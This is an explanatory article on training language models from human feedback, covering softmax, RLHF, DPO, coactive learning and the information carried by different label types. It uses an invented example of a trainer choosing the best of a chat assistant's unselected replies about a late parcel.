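# Training a language model by choosing a better alternative from its own unselected outputs

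## How feedback changes what a language model is likely to say

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by picking from among the likely ones. Developers train such models partly on human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and training then makes the kinds of answers they approve of more probable. When a model answers badly, a human trainer can give binary feedback, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one output, by marking the answer as bad. Alternatively, the trainer can look at other answers the model was fairly likely to give and pick the best of them. This second procedure has no settled name, so it is called "alternative-choice feedback" here. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of exactly this procedure, so the evidence for or against it comes from related methods, such as training on pairs of answers, penalising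 bad answers, and training a model on its own samples. All of these methods change the model's output probabilities.

### From scores to sentences

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which commonly becomes two tokens, "learn" and "-ing". At each step the model takes the prompt and whatever it has written so far and computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

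$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Probabilities must add up to one, so training cannot make one token more likely without making others less likely.

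The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the output. In the textbook example, once the model has written "all", the next word is "the" with probability 0.77, so the two-word continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Products like this shrink quickly. A reply of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. When they think of the model as a probability distribution over complete outputs for each prompt, they call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

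The output the user sees depends on the decoding method as well as the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt always produces the same text. Jurafsky and Martin note that this text tends to be generic and repetitive, and that most systems instead sample each token at random according to its probability. Each odd token is unlikely, but there are so many of them that pure sampling picks one often enough to spoil the sentence. A common remedy is to divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, making sampling nearly greedy.

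Even greedy decoding may not find the most probable complete output, because it chooses the most probable next token at each step without considering what follows. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.5 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, while another opening token has probability 0.4 and its best continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses the first token and produces an output with probability 0.25, although the other output has probability 0.36. So the answer a trainer sees is one of many the model could have given, and not always the most probable.

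### Four replies about a late parcel

The arithmetic from here on uses a small invented example. A customer asks a shop's chat assistant about a late parcel, and the model has four candidates. A candidate is a complete output the model could give to the prompt, together with its probability.

| Candidate | Reply | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Blames the courier | 0.60 |
| B | Promises delivery tomorrow, without knowing | 0.20 |
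| C | Apologises and explains how to trace the parcel | 0.15 |
| D | Quotes the refund policy | 0.05 |

Real replies of this length would have far smaller probabilities and far more alternatives, but an example with four replies whose probabilities add up to one is easier to follow.

The model selects A, leaving B, C and D as unselected alternatives. Under sampling, the customer would get A 60% of the time and C about 15% of the time. The trainer thinks C is the best of the four and B is worse than A, because blaming the courier is unhelpful, but an unfounded promise may lead a customer to leave work for a delivery that never comes. B is also the second most likely reply, which will matter once training starts to lower A's probability.

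### Training on good examples

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It becomes good at continuing text but remains poor at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a pretrained model, asked for the capital of France, might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?"

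Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects prompts with good answers, written by people or by a stronger model, and adjusts the model's parameters to minimise

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

averaged over the examples, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The loss is small when the model gives the target answer a high probability, so each update pushes that answer up, token by token. The quantity of data varies a good deal. Lambert puts the instruction-tuning stage of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, at around 10,000 examples, and that of Tülu 3, a later open model, at around a million.

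This kind of fine-tuning needs only a target answer and no bad answer to compare it with, which is both convenient and a weakness. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the loss does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model towards every demonstration in the dataset, including the poor ones.

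### Turning comparisons into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of output quality to train a model. It usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. People compare outputs for the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that score well on those predictions.

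In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried asking people to score outputs, but found that they struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful, so the researchers showed labelers four continuations sampled from the model and asked them to choose the best. With 5,000 such choices, they trained a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Later work mostly used two outputs at a time. This gives a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for one prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. A trainer who prefers C to A in the parcel example has supplied one such pair.

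The second model is called a reward model. It is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x, y)$, for a prompt and an answer. To fit it, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

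The symbol $\succ$ means "a person prefers", $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing outputs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. One way to read the formula is that a person perceives each answer's true reward plus random noise, and picks the answer whose perceived reward is higher. If the true rewards are equal, each answer has an even chance of being picked. If they differ by 1, the better answer has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. The same formula applies to the four-way choices in the work of Ziegler and colleagues, with four terms in the denominator instead of two.

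The developer fits the reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs, which pushes the preferred answer's reward above the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Comparisons can therefore rank a set of answers without revealing whether any of them is good. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer in a preference dataset is often merely better than the alternatives the labeler saw, and all of the answers shown may be wrong.

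### Chasing reward on a leash

With a reward model in hand, the developer could train the language model simply to maximise reward. This works badly. The reward model has learned from a limited set of outputs, and its scores mean little far away from them. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

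The first term is the average reward of the outputs the policy produces. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training started, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

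The KL divergence of the current policy from the starting policy is zero when the two agree, and its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the starting policy gave two outputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the current policy gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.51 nats.

The KL penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable. Stiennon and colleagues also relied on it to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. Ziegler and colleagues made it part of the task itself. They asked people to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they let the policy move further from its starting point, reward went up and the samples became less natural.

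Sampling words is a discrete step, so the developer cannot directly differentiate the average reward through it. Reinforcement learning instead has the model generate outputs, scores them with a reward model, and shifts probability towards those that scored well. For years, the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each shift.

The objective also has an exact solution on paper. One can fold the KL term into the average, divide by $\beta$, and recognise what remains as the KL divergence between the policy and a reweighted copy of the reference model, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

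$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Put plainly, an output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$.

For any two outputs, $Z(x)$ cancels, and the odds between them change by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. A reward lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 1.22 when $\beta$ is 1 and by 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The new odds still depend on the starting probabilities. An output that the reference model rates a million times less likely than a rival needs a reward lead of 13.8$\beta$ to become equally likely, and an output with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes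 this as a general property of training with this penalty, which reweights responses that the base model already supports and gives no probability to those it rules out.

This ideal solution assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over outputs, and it depends on $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible output, which nobody can compute. Actual training approaches the solution in small steps on a finite sample, and the steps it takes can matter as much as the solution itself.

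### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to use the solution without computing $Z(x)$. Write $g(y)$ for the gain in an output's log-probability since training began:

$$g(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

For the best policy, rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of this gain:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, g(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

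The last term is the same for every output to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between rewards, so the term vanishes. What remains is a loss that the developer can apply directly to the language model. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO, and for one preference pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

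Here $g$ refers to the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$. $g(y_w)$ measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred output from its starting value, and is negative if the probability has fallen. $g(y_l)$ measures the same for the rejected output. Their difference, the margin, is how much the preferred output has gained relative to the rejected one. Multiplying the margin by $\beta$ gives a difference in reward, which $\sigma$ converts into the probability that a person would choose the preferred output. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small.

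When people sometimes disagree about which of two outputs is better, a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, because a smaller change in the policy is enough to account for the same preference. If every label favors the same output, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and no finite margin minimizes it.

Each update pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, with a weight that depends on how wrong the current ordering is. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is zero and the weight is one half. The weight shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, and rises towards one if the margin becomes increasingly negative. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the margin, both outputs can become less likely during training, as long as the log-probability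 of $y_l$ falls faster.

In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO. Lambert reads later comparisons as putting DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning, but developers still use it widely because it is much simpler to run. Preference training of either kind is now one of several parts of the training process. Leading models go through many rounds of it, along with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

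### Whose outputs the trainer judges

The outputs in a preference pair can be on-policy, meaning that the model being trained generated them, or off-policy, meaning that they came from another model, a person or a fixed dataset. In the parcel example, C is on-policy, while a reply that a customer-service manager writes from scratch is off-policy, even if it is better.

Reinforcement learning researchers call data on-policy only if it comes from the exact version of the policy being updated. Lambert explains that people who work on preferences use the term more loosely, for outputs from the current family of models, such as the checkpoint produced by supervised fine-tuning. The original recipe for DPO is on-policy in this looser sense because it samples both outputs of each pair from the reference model. Many developers instead reuse public datasets of other models' outputs. Rafailov and colleagues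 suggest that these developers first fine-tune on the preferred outputs, so that the reference model at least resembles the source of the data.

On-policy data becomes outdated during training, because each update moves the model away from the version that produced the data. Ziegler and colleagues compared collecting all their human judgements on the original model's outputs with collecting new ones on the updated model's outputs as training went on. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the model trained with new judgements 71% of the time. The two methods did about equally well at continuing a passage in a given style, perhaps because the style tasks needed little data.

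## What the trainer is asked to choose between

Alternative-choice feedback begins after the model has answered. In the parcel example, the model sends reply A, which blames the courier. The system then gathers the model's most likely candidates other than A and shows them to the trainer, who picks the best one. Here the trainer picks C, which apologises and explains how to trace the parcel. The system stores the prompt, the model's reply, the list the trainer saw and the trainer's choice, and the developer turns these into training data.

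### What one click establishes

The click can most obviously be used as a preference pair, with C preferred and A rejected. This pair targets the fault directly, because A is the reply the model is most likely to give again. But it is unsafe to use if the trainer never compared C with A. Suppose the system had missed C, and the trainer had to choose between B, the unfounded promise, and D, the refund policy. A trainer who thought B was worse than A but better than D would choose B, and the click would be recorded as "B beats A". Training on that record would push the model towards promises it cannot keep. A thumbs-down on A does not rule this out, because a trainer can dislike A and like every alternative even less. The remedy is to keep A on the screen and have the trainer confirm that the chosen reply is better than A.

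The same click supports two more pairs, C over B and C over D. These are safer inferences if the trainer read the whole list. They don't establish how B compares with D, and they don't directly affect A.

The developer can also ignore the losing replies and fine-tune on C alone, as if it were a human-written demonstration. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *RLHF after Fine-Tuning Davinci?*, recommends a simple version in which the developer generates about three completions at a temperature above zero and saves the best one to the training set. This method assumes that C is good, not merely the best of a poor list.

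### How it differs from other feedback

| Format | What the person does | Source of the better output |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Marks one output as bad | None is named |
| Comparison of two fresh samples | Picks the better of two new outputs | The model |
| Full ranking | Puts every output on a list in order | The model |
| Correction | Edits the model's output | The model and the person |
| Written demonstration | Writes an answer from scratch | The person |
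| Automatic best-of-n | Nothing, since a program picks | The model |
| Alternative-choice feedback | Picks the best of the outputs the model did not give | The model |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) classifies feedback partly by whether a person judges one output or compares several, and by whether the person only observes or helps produce the output. By these criteria, alternative-choice feedback is a comparison. The resulting data looks more like that from a correction, since it can pair the output the model gave with a better one.

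Alternative-choice feedback is close to an ordinary comparison. If the system samples the alternatives and leaves A on the list, the trainer is comparing four replies, one of which the customer received. Commercial products already collect similar feedback. Lambert describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under chat replies, side-by-side choices between two replies, and image generators such as Midjourney, which shows several pictures for each prompt and whose developer trains on the user's selection.

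Ranking four outputs from best to worst gives six pairwise comparisons, while picking only the best gives three. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work in which rankings outperformed binary comparisons, but also note that ranking takes more effort from the labeler.

Correcting an output takes longer than marking its errors. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) had ten people, mostly translation students, do both with machine translations of TED talks from English into German. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its wrong words. The participants also tended to over-edit, leaving only 3 sentences untouched when correcting, against 273 when marking. Some errors of meaning survived because the faulty sentence read smoothly and the editor was busy with more obvious problems. A trainer who picks C from a list types nothing but cannot repair C. *Principled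 Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), a theoretical study of learning from corrections, names preference, supervision and reward in its subtitle, so an edit, like a click, can serve as more than one kind of training data.

In automatic best-of-n, the system generates several completions for each prompt and a reward model scores them. Lambert writes that the developer can train on either the best completion for every prompt or the highest-scoring completions overall, which may leave some prompts with none. The scorer's accuracy limits both methods. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) makes the same point about choosing among answers when the model is in use, and adds that a language model judging its own answers may be unreliable on individual cases even if its errors average out over a large dataset.

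### Building the list

A language model has too many possible outputs to list, so the system has to search for likely ones. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, extends each by one token, and retains those with the highest total probability. In the earlier example of greedy decoding, a beam search that kept two partial outputs would retain both openings and find the output with probability 0.36 that greedy decoding missed. "The next most likely candidates" most naturally means the results of beam search, but these often share most of their words.

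Repeated sampling is simpler. The system reruns the model several times and discards duplicates. Ten draws in the parcel example would produce about six copies of A. The chance that C appears at least once is $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or 80%, and for D it is 40%. Sampling therefore gives a varied but incomplete list, and a trainer may never see the reply they would have chosen.

Total probability favors short answers because it tends to fall with each added token. A 10-token reply with probability 0.8 at each token has a total probability of 0.11, thousands of times that of the earlier 100-token reply, even though the longer reply has a higher probability, 0.9, at each token. No fixed cut-off on total probability, such as "at least 5%", can work for both. It is more sensible to compare an output's average log-probability per token with that of the selected output, or to accept whatever ordinary sampling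 returns.

Near-duplicates waste the trainer's attention. In speech recognition, where programs often produce a list of guesses, *Can Generative Large Language Models Perform ASR Error Correction?* (2023) gives an example in which the top three all lie within one edit of the same sentence. For the parcel reply, "sorry for the delay" and "sorry about the delay" would fill two places on the list with one real option, and a click on either would record only a preference for one preposition over the other. The system can group such replies and show one from each group. If the group's probability is meant to describe what the model tends to do, it should be the sum of its members' probabilities, since the customer gets the same answer either way.

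### Offering single tokens

The list can also be limited to alternatives for a single word. The trainer clicks on a word, and the system shows the other tokens the model rated highly at that position. In reply B, the trainer might replace "tomorrow" with "soon", and the model would then rewrite the rest of the sentence. The probabilities are exact and require no extra computation, because the model already computes them when it writes the reply.

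A person can often point to the exact word that spoils a mostly sound answer, which is a good reason to collect preferences about single tokens. A thumbs-down on the whole answer doesn't record which word was at fault, so the training algorithm has to work that out from many such judgements. A preference about the next token applies directly to the model's next-token probabilities, so the developer may not need a reward model or reinforcement learning. The obvious way to train on such preferences is to raise the probability of good tokens and lower that of bad ones, though other losses might be more stable.

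The argument works best for local mistakes, such as a wrong name or date. Reply A has no single bad word, because its fault is the decision to blame someone else. Kreutzer and colleagues found a similar limit in translation, where participants could not mark missing words or word-order problems. Agreement between annotators was also poor, at 0.20 on how much of a sentence to mark as wrong and 0.54 on how much to edit, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Training on either markings or edits still improved a translation model. *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) kept the same basic interface. Every token was a button, and three professional translators clicked the incorrect tokens.

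Marking an error shows where it is but doesn't supply a replacement. *An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that does both. The program turned questions into database queries, building each query one decision at a time. When the probability of its preferred decision fell below a threshold, it asked the user a multiple-choice question, and the answer became a training target. On a standard set of questions, a program that started with 10% of the usual training data came within 2 percentage points of one trained on full expert annotations, using less than a tenth as many annotations. This is alternative-choice feedback on a single step, except that the program's uncertainty triggers the question, whereas in the parcel case a bad answer does. The options in a database query are also fewer and better defined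 than those for the next word in an apology.

### When the favourite was not the answer, and when nothing will do

Because most systems sample, the selected output may not be the most likely one. Suppose the customer received D. The unselected alternatives then include A, which is twelve times as likely as D under the model. The definition still holds if "next most likely" means the most likely candidates other than the selected output, but the value of the record changes. If the trainer picks C, the pair "C over D" matches the model's existing ranking, since C has probability 0.15 and D has 0.05. The comparison between C and A is more important, so the system should include A in the list.

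A trainer may also find every option unacceptable. The interface therefore needs a "none of these" button, since a forced choice would turn the least bad reply into a training target. Yao and colleagues gave such cases a weight of zero, which removed them from training. They had also tried a negative weight, to push the program away from the rejected decision, but this disturbed training without correcting the mistake. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, researchers commonly treat a tie as evidence that two outputs are equally good, but drop the query if the labeler calls the outputs incomparable. A list marked "none of these" should likewise be dropped, although any thumbs-down the trainer gave A still counts.

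### Re-ranking a robot's plans

The closest precedent with a real list of the machine's own alternatives comes from robotics. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, taught robots how people like objects moved, for instance that a carton of eggs should stay upright and close to the counter. A planner sampled several paths, and a scoring function ranked them. If the user preferred a lower-ranked path, the robot updated its scoring weights $w$:

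$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(x, \bar{y}) - \phi(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the path the robot ranked first, $\bar{y}$ is the path the user chose, and $\phi$ is a list of measured features, such as how far the object tilts. The update favours features that have higher values in the chosen path than in the top-ranked one.

The researchers compared three ways of offering alternatives on checkout tasks. In the first, the user went down the ranking and clicked on the first path that was better than the top one. In the second, the user watched the five top-ranked paths and clicked on the best. In the third, the user was offered five random paths. The robot learned most slowly from the random paths, though it did learn eventually. Kaufmann and colleagues judged the other two methods roughly equivalent. Clicking on the first improvement is practical because the user compares paths directly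 with the top-ranked one and can stop early.

The experiment is some evidence, but not proof, that alternatives a machine rates highly train it better than arbitrary ones. Jain and colleagues used the random list to imitate a robot that could not work out its own best path, so the quality of the robot's proposal may have changed along with that of the alternatives. Also, a robot planner's score estimates how good a path is, whereas a language model may give a phrase a high probability only because it is common.

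The same work also compares treating the click as a preference with treating it as a plain target. One algorithm assumed only that the path the user supplied was an improvement. A second, similar except for its update step, treated every such path as ideal and accumulated contradictory examples over time. On a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, the first averaged 0.89 on checkout tasks and the second 0.45. On household tasks the scores were 0.85 and 0.54.

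Similar paths were a problem here too, so the researchers placed imaginary obstacles in the way of paths the planner had already found, which forced it to find different ones. When five people then trained a robot themselves, they used about three clicks and two physical corrections per task, and took 5.5 minutes on average. An earlier paper from the group, *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), found that people favoured re-ranking for easy tasks and relied more on moving the arm by hand as the tasks got harder.

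### What a guarantee requires

The robot's update rule comes from coactive learning, a theory of learning from small improvements. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, consider a system that presents an output $y_t$ in each round and a user who returns a better one, $\bar{y}_t$, which need not be the best possible output, $y_t^*$. The user has a utility function $U$ that the system never sees. The feedback is "α-informative" if

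$$U(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - U(x_t,y_t) \ge \alpha\,\big[U(x_t,y_t^*) - U(x_t,y_t)\big] - \xi_t$$

The user's output closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap in value between the system's output and the ideal one, and $\xi_t$ accounts for any shortfall. If the system offers A, which the trainer values at 2, and the best imaginable reply is worth 8, then choosing C, worth 5, closes half the gap, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

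Regret is the average amount by which the system's outputs fall short of the ideal ones. For a utility that is a weighted sum of features, the researchers proved that regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{2R\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t$$

where $w_*$ holds the user's true weights and $R$ is the largest possible length of a feature vector. If the user always meets the standard, the second term vanishes, and four times as many rounds halve the bound. Weak feedback slows learning without preventing it. No coactive algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general, even if the user always returns the ideal output.

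In the proof, each update increases the inner product of the learned and true weight vectors by exactly the improvement the user made. The system always presents its own top-scoring output, so no update reinforces a direction the learned weights already favour, and their vector's length is therefore at most $2R\sqrt{T}$. Since the inner product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, this limits the total improvement. Dividing that limit by $\alpha T$ gives the bound.

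In coactive learning the user may look anywhere for a better output, but here the trainer can only pick from the list, so the best item on the list limits $\alpha$. A list with nothing better than A contributes only to the error term. The proof also assumes that the system presents its top-scoring output, which a model that samples its replies often does not do.

People seem able to give the right kind of feedback. Shivaswamy and Joachims examined the searches of 16 students and reordered each page of results so that the ones the student had clicked came first. The new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, according to human assessors' ratings.

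### How far anyone has tested it

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to compare alternative-choice feedback with thumbs-down training in a language model. Ziegler and colleagues came close with their four-way choices, 60,000 of which OpenAI used for its main summarisation models. They offered four options to get more judgements from labelers for each prompt read. But none of the four samples had already gone to a user as the answer, and the choices trained a reward model.

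The closest experiment with published results is in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024). A model wrote a draft, received an improved version, and trained on the pair with DPO. The feedback was simulated, without human participants. A separate "expert" model generated five candidates, and the simulation returned the first that scored higher than the draft. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on choices between two of the model's own samples. They used GPT-4 to judge each trained model's outputs against the original model's. For summaries, the model trained on improved drafts won 67% of the time, and the one trained on its own paired samples won 56%. For helpful replies, the figures were 59% and 54%.

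This supports learning from small improvements to a given answer, but not using the model's own alternatives. The better text came from a stronger writer, and the arm that used only the model's own outputs did worse. That arm had just two samples to choose between, so more samples might have narrowed the difference.

One variation shows what can happen when "C beats A" is recorded without checking. In the noisy runs, if none of the expert's candidates beat the draft, the simulation still returned the best of them and labelled it an improvement. These false records became more common as the model improved and its drafts became harder to beat, exceeding 35% of the pairs for summaries and 45% for helpful replies, but the final win rates barely changed. A language model can evidently tolerate many such mistakes when the wrongly preferred text still comes from a capable writer. Tucker and colleagues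 did not test false records that favour the model's own rejected replies, which might be as harmful as B.

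## How much a choice says that a thumbs-down does not

When a trainer gives a thumbs-down to reply A, which blames the courier, the developer learns that A was bad. The developer also learns which reply to favour instead if the trainer clicks on C, which explains how to trace the parcel. Information theory provides a way to measure this extra information, but the amount depends on how predictable and consistent the trainers are.

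### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down therefore carries at most 1 bit. A choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a choice among four carries at most 2. If the system leaves A off the list and shows only B, C and D, the limit falls to 1.58 bits.

Choosing one reply from four yields three preference pairs. Together they carry at most 2 bits, not 3, because the same reply wins all three. A full ranking of four replies has 24 possible orders, so it carries up to 4.6 bits. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) uses the one-bit limit on each comparison to derive a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed to determine a ranking. For four replies in an unknown order, at least five are needed.

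Real labels fall short of these limits, partly because people's answers are predictable. The entropy of an answer measures how unpredictable it is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. An answer cannot carry more information than its entropy, and *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (2019) therefore recommends questions whose two answers are equally likely. If trainers reject 90% of the replies they see, each label carries at most 0.47 bits. Unprompted reactions can be far more lopsided. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart-shaped "Love" reaction to about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, the presence or absence of a heart carries 0.011 bits, and it takes almost 90 messages to make up one bit. The list of alternatives has a milder form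 of this problem. A trainer who opens it because A was bad will seldom choose A, so a list of four that includes A yields closer to 1.58 bits than 2.

People also make mistakes and disagree. If a trainer presses the wrong button one time in ten, a label that could have carried 1 bit carries 0.53 bits. If the error rate is one in four, it carries 0.19. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two researchers labelled the same 204 comparisons between answers. They agreed on 55% of those that were hardest for a language model acting as judge, and on 82% of those where it was most confident. If each rater independently picks the better answer with the same probability, 55% agreement implies a probability of about 66%, and 82% agreement implies 90%. A label then carries 0.07 bits on a hard comparison and 0.53 on an easy one.

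The count has nothing to do with whether the information is useful. A choice between two near-identical apologies can carry a full bit.

### Predicting a choice among several replies

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from two outputs to longer lists. In the version that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use to analyse RLHF, the probability that a person chooses output $y_i$ from a list of $k$ is

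$$P(y_i \mid x, \text{list}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With only two outputs, dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives

$$P(y_1 \mid x, \text{list}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose the trainer's rewards are 2 for C, 1 for A, 0.5 for D and 0 for B. The model predicts that the trainer will choose C 58% of the time, A 21%, D 13% and B 8%. A developer who knew these four rewards, but not which reply each belonged to, would gain about 0.4 bits from a click, a fifth of the theoretical limit.

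The model treats a full ranking as a series of choices, in which the trainer picks the best reply, then the best of those that remain, and so on. It multiplies the probabilities of these choices to get the probability of the ranking. Lambert mentions the Starling models as an early case of training on whole rankings. For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead split each ranking into pairs and applied Bradley-Terry to them. Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods converge on the true reward when rewards are weighted sums of known features, and that using the whole ranking is more efficient when there is a lot of data. Practice may differ, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes later work in which splitting gave better results and needed less computation.

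The Plackett-Luce model also assumes that the odds between two replies do not depend on what else is on the list. This assumption fails when the list contains near-duplicates. Between C and A alone, the rewards above give C a 73% chance. If the list also contains a second copy of C with one preposition changed, the predicted chance that the trainer picks one of the two copies rises to 84%, although the trainer has no new reason to like the apology. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) relies on the same assumption to derive a theoretical saving from longer lists. Its proof puts several copies of two outputs on one list and counts the ranking as several independent comparisons. The paper acknowledges that the saving may be an artefact of the model, since a person is unlikely to judge each copy afresh.

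### Better than what?

A thumbs-down records that reply A falls below the trainer's standard for an acceptable reply, which a choice does not, though that standard varies between trainers. But a thumbs-down doesn't identify a better answer. After a thumbs-down on A, the developer has no reason to prefer C to B, and if training simply lowers A's probability, which reply becomes more likely depends largely on the model's existing habits.

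A choice supplies the better answer, but like any comparison it only ranks the replies, so it cannot show whether any of them is good. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, raise this objection to comparisons of robot behaviour. Someone who sees two poor attempts can at best call them equal and cannot record that both are poor.

An experiment with art experts shows how ratings and comparisons complement each other. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Each expert rated the paintings in one category from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The comparisons produced more consistent rankings but no usable scale. The researchers used two statistical methods to turn the comparisons into scores, and the results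 differed by 0.28 points on average. The difference fell to 0.16 when they fixed the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on.

After picking C, the trainer could also mark whether it is good enough to send, which the choice alone does not show. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this format with single words. Participants pick the most positive word from a list and then label it positive or negative. For a list of four, the label raises the maximum information in a response from 2 bits to 3. Although it adds at most one bit, the label is especially useful to a developer who plans to fine-tune on C alone, because it distinguishes a good example from the least bad one.

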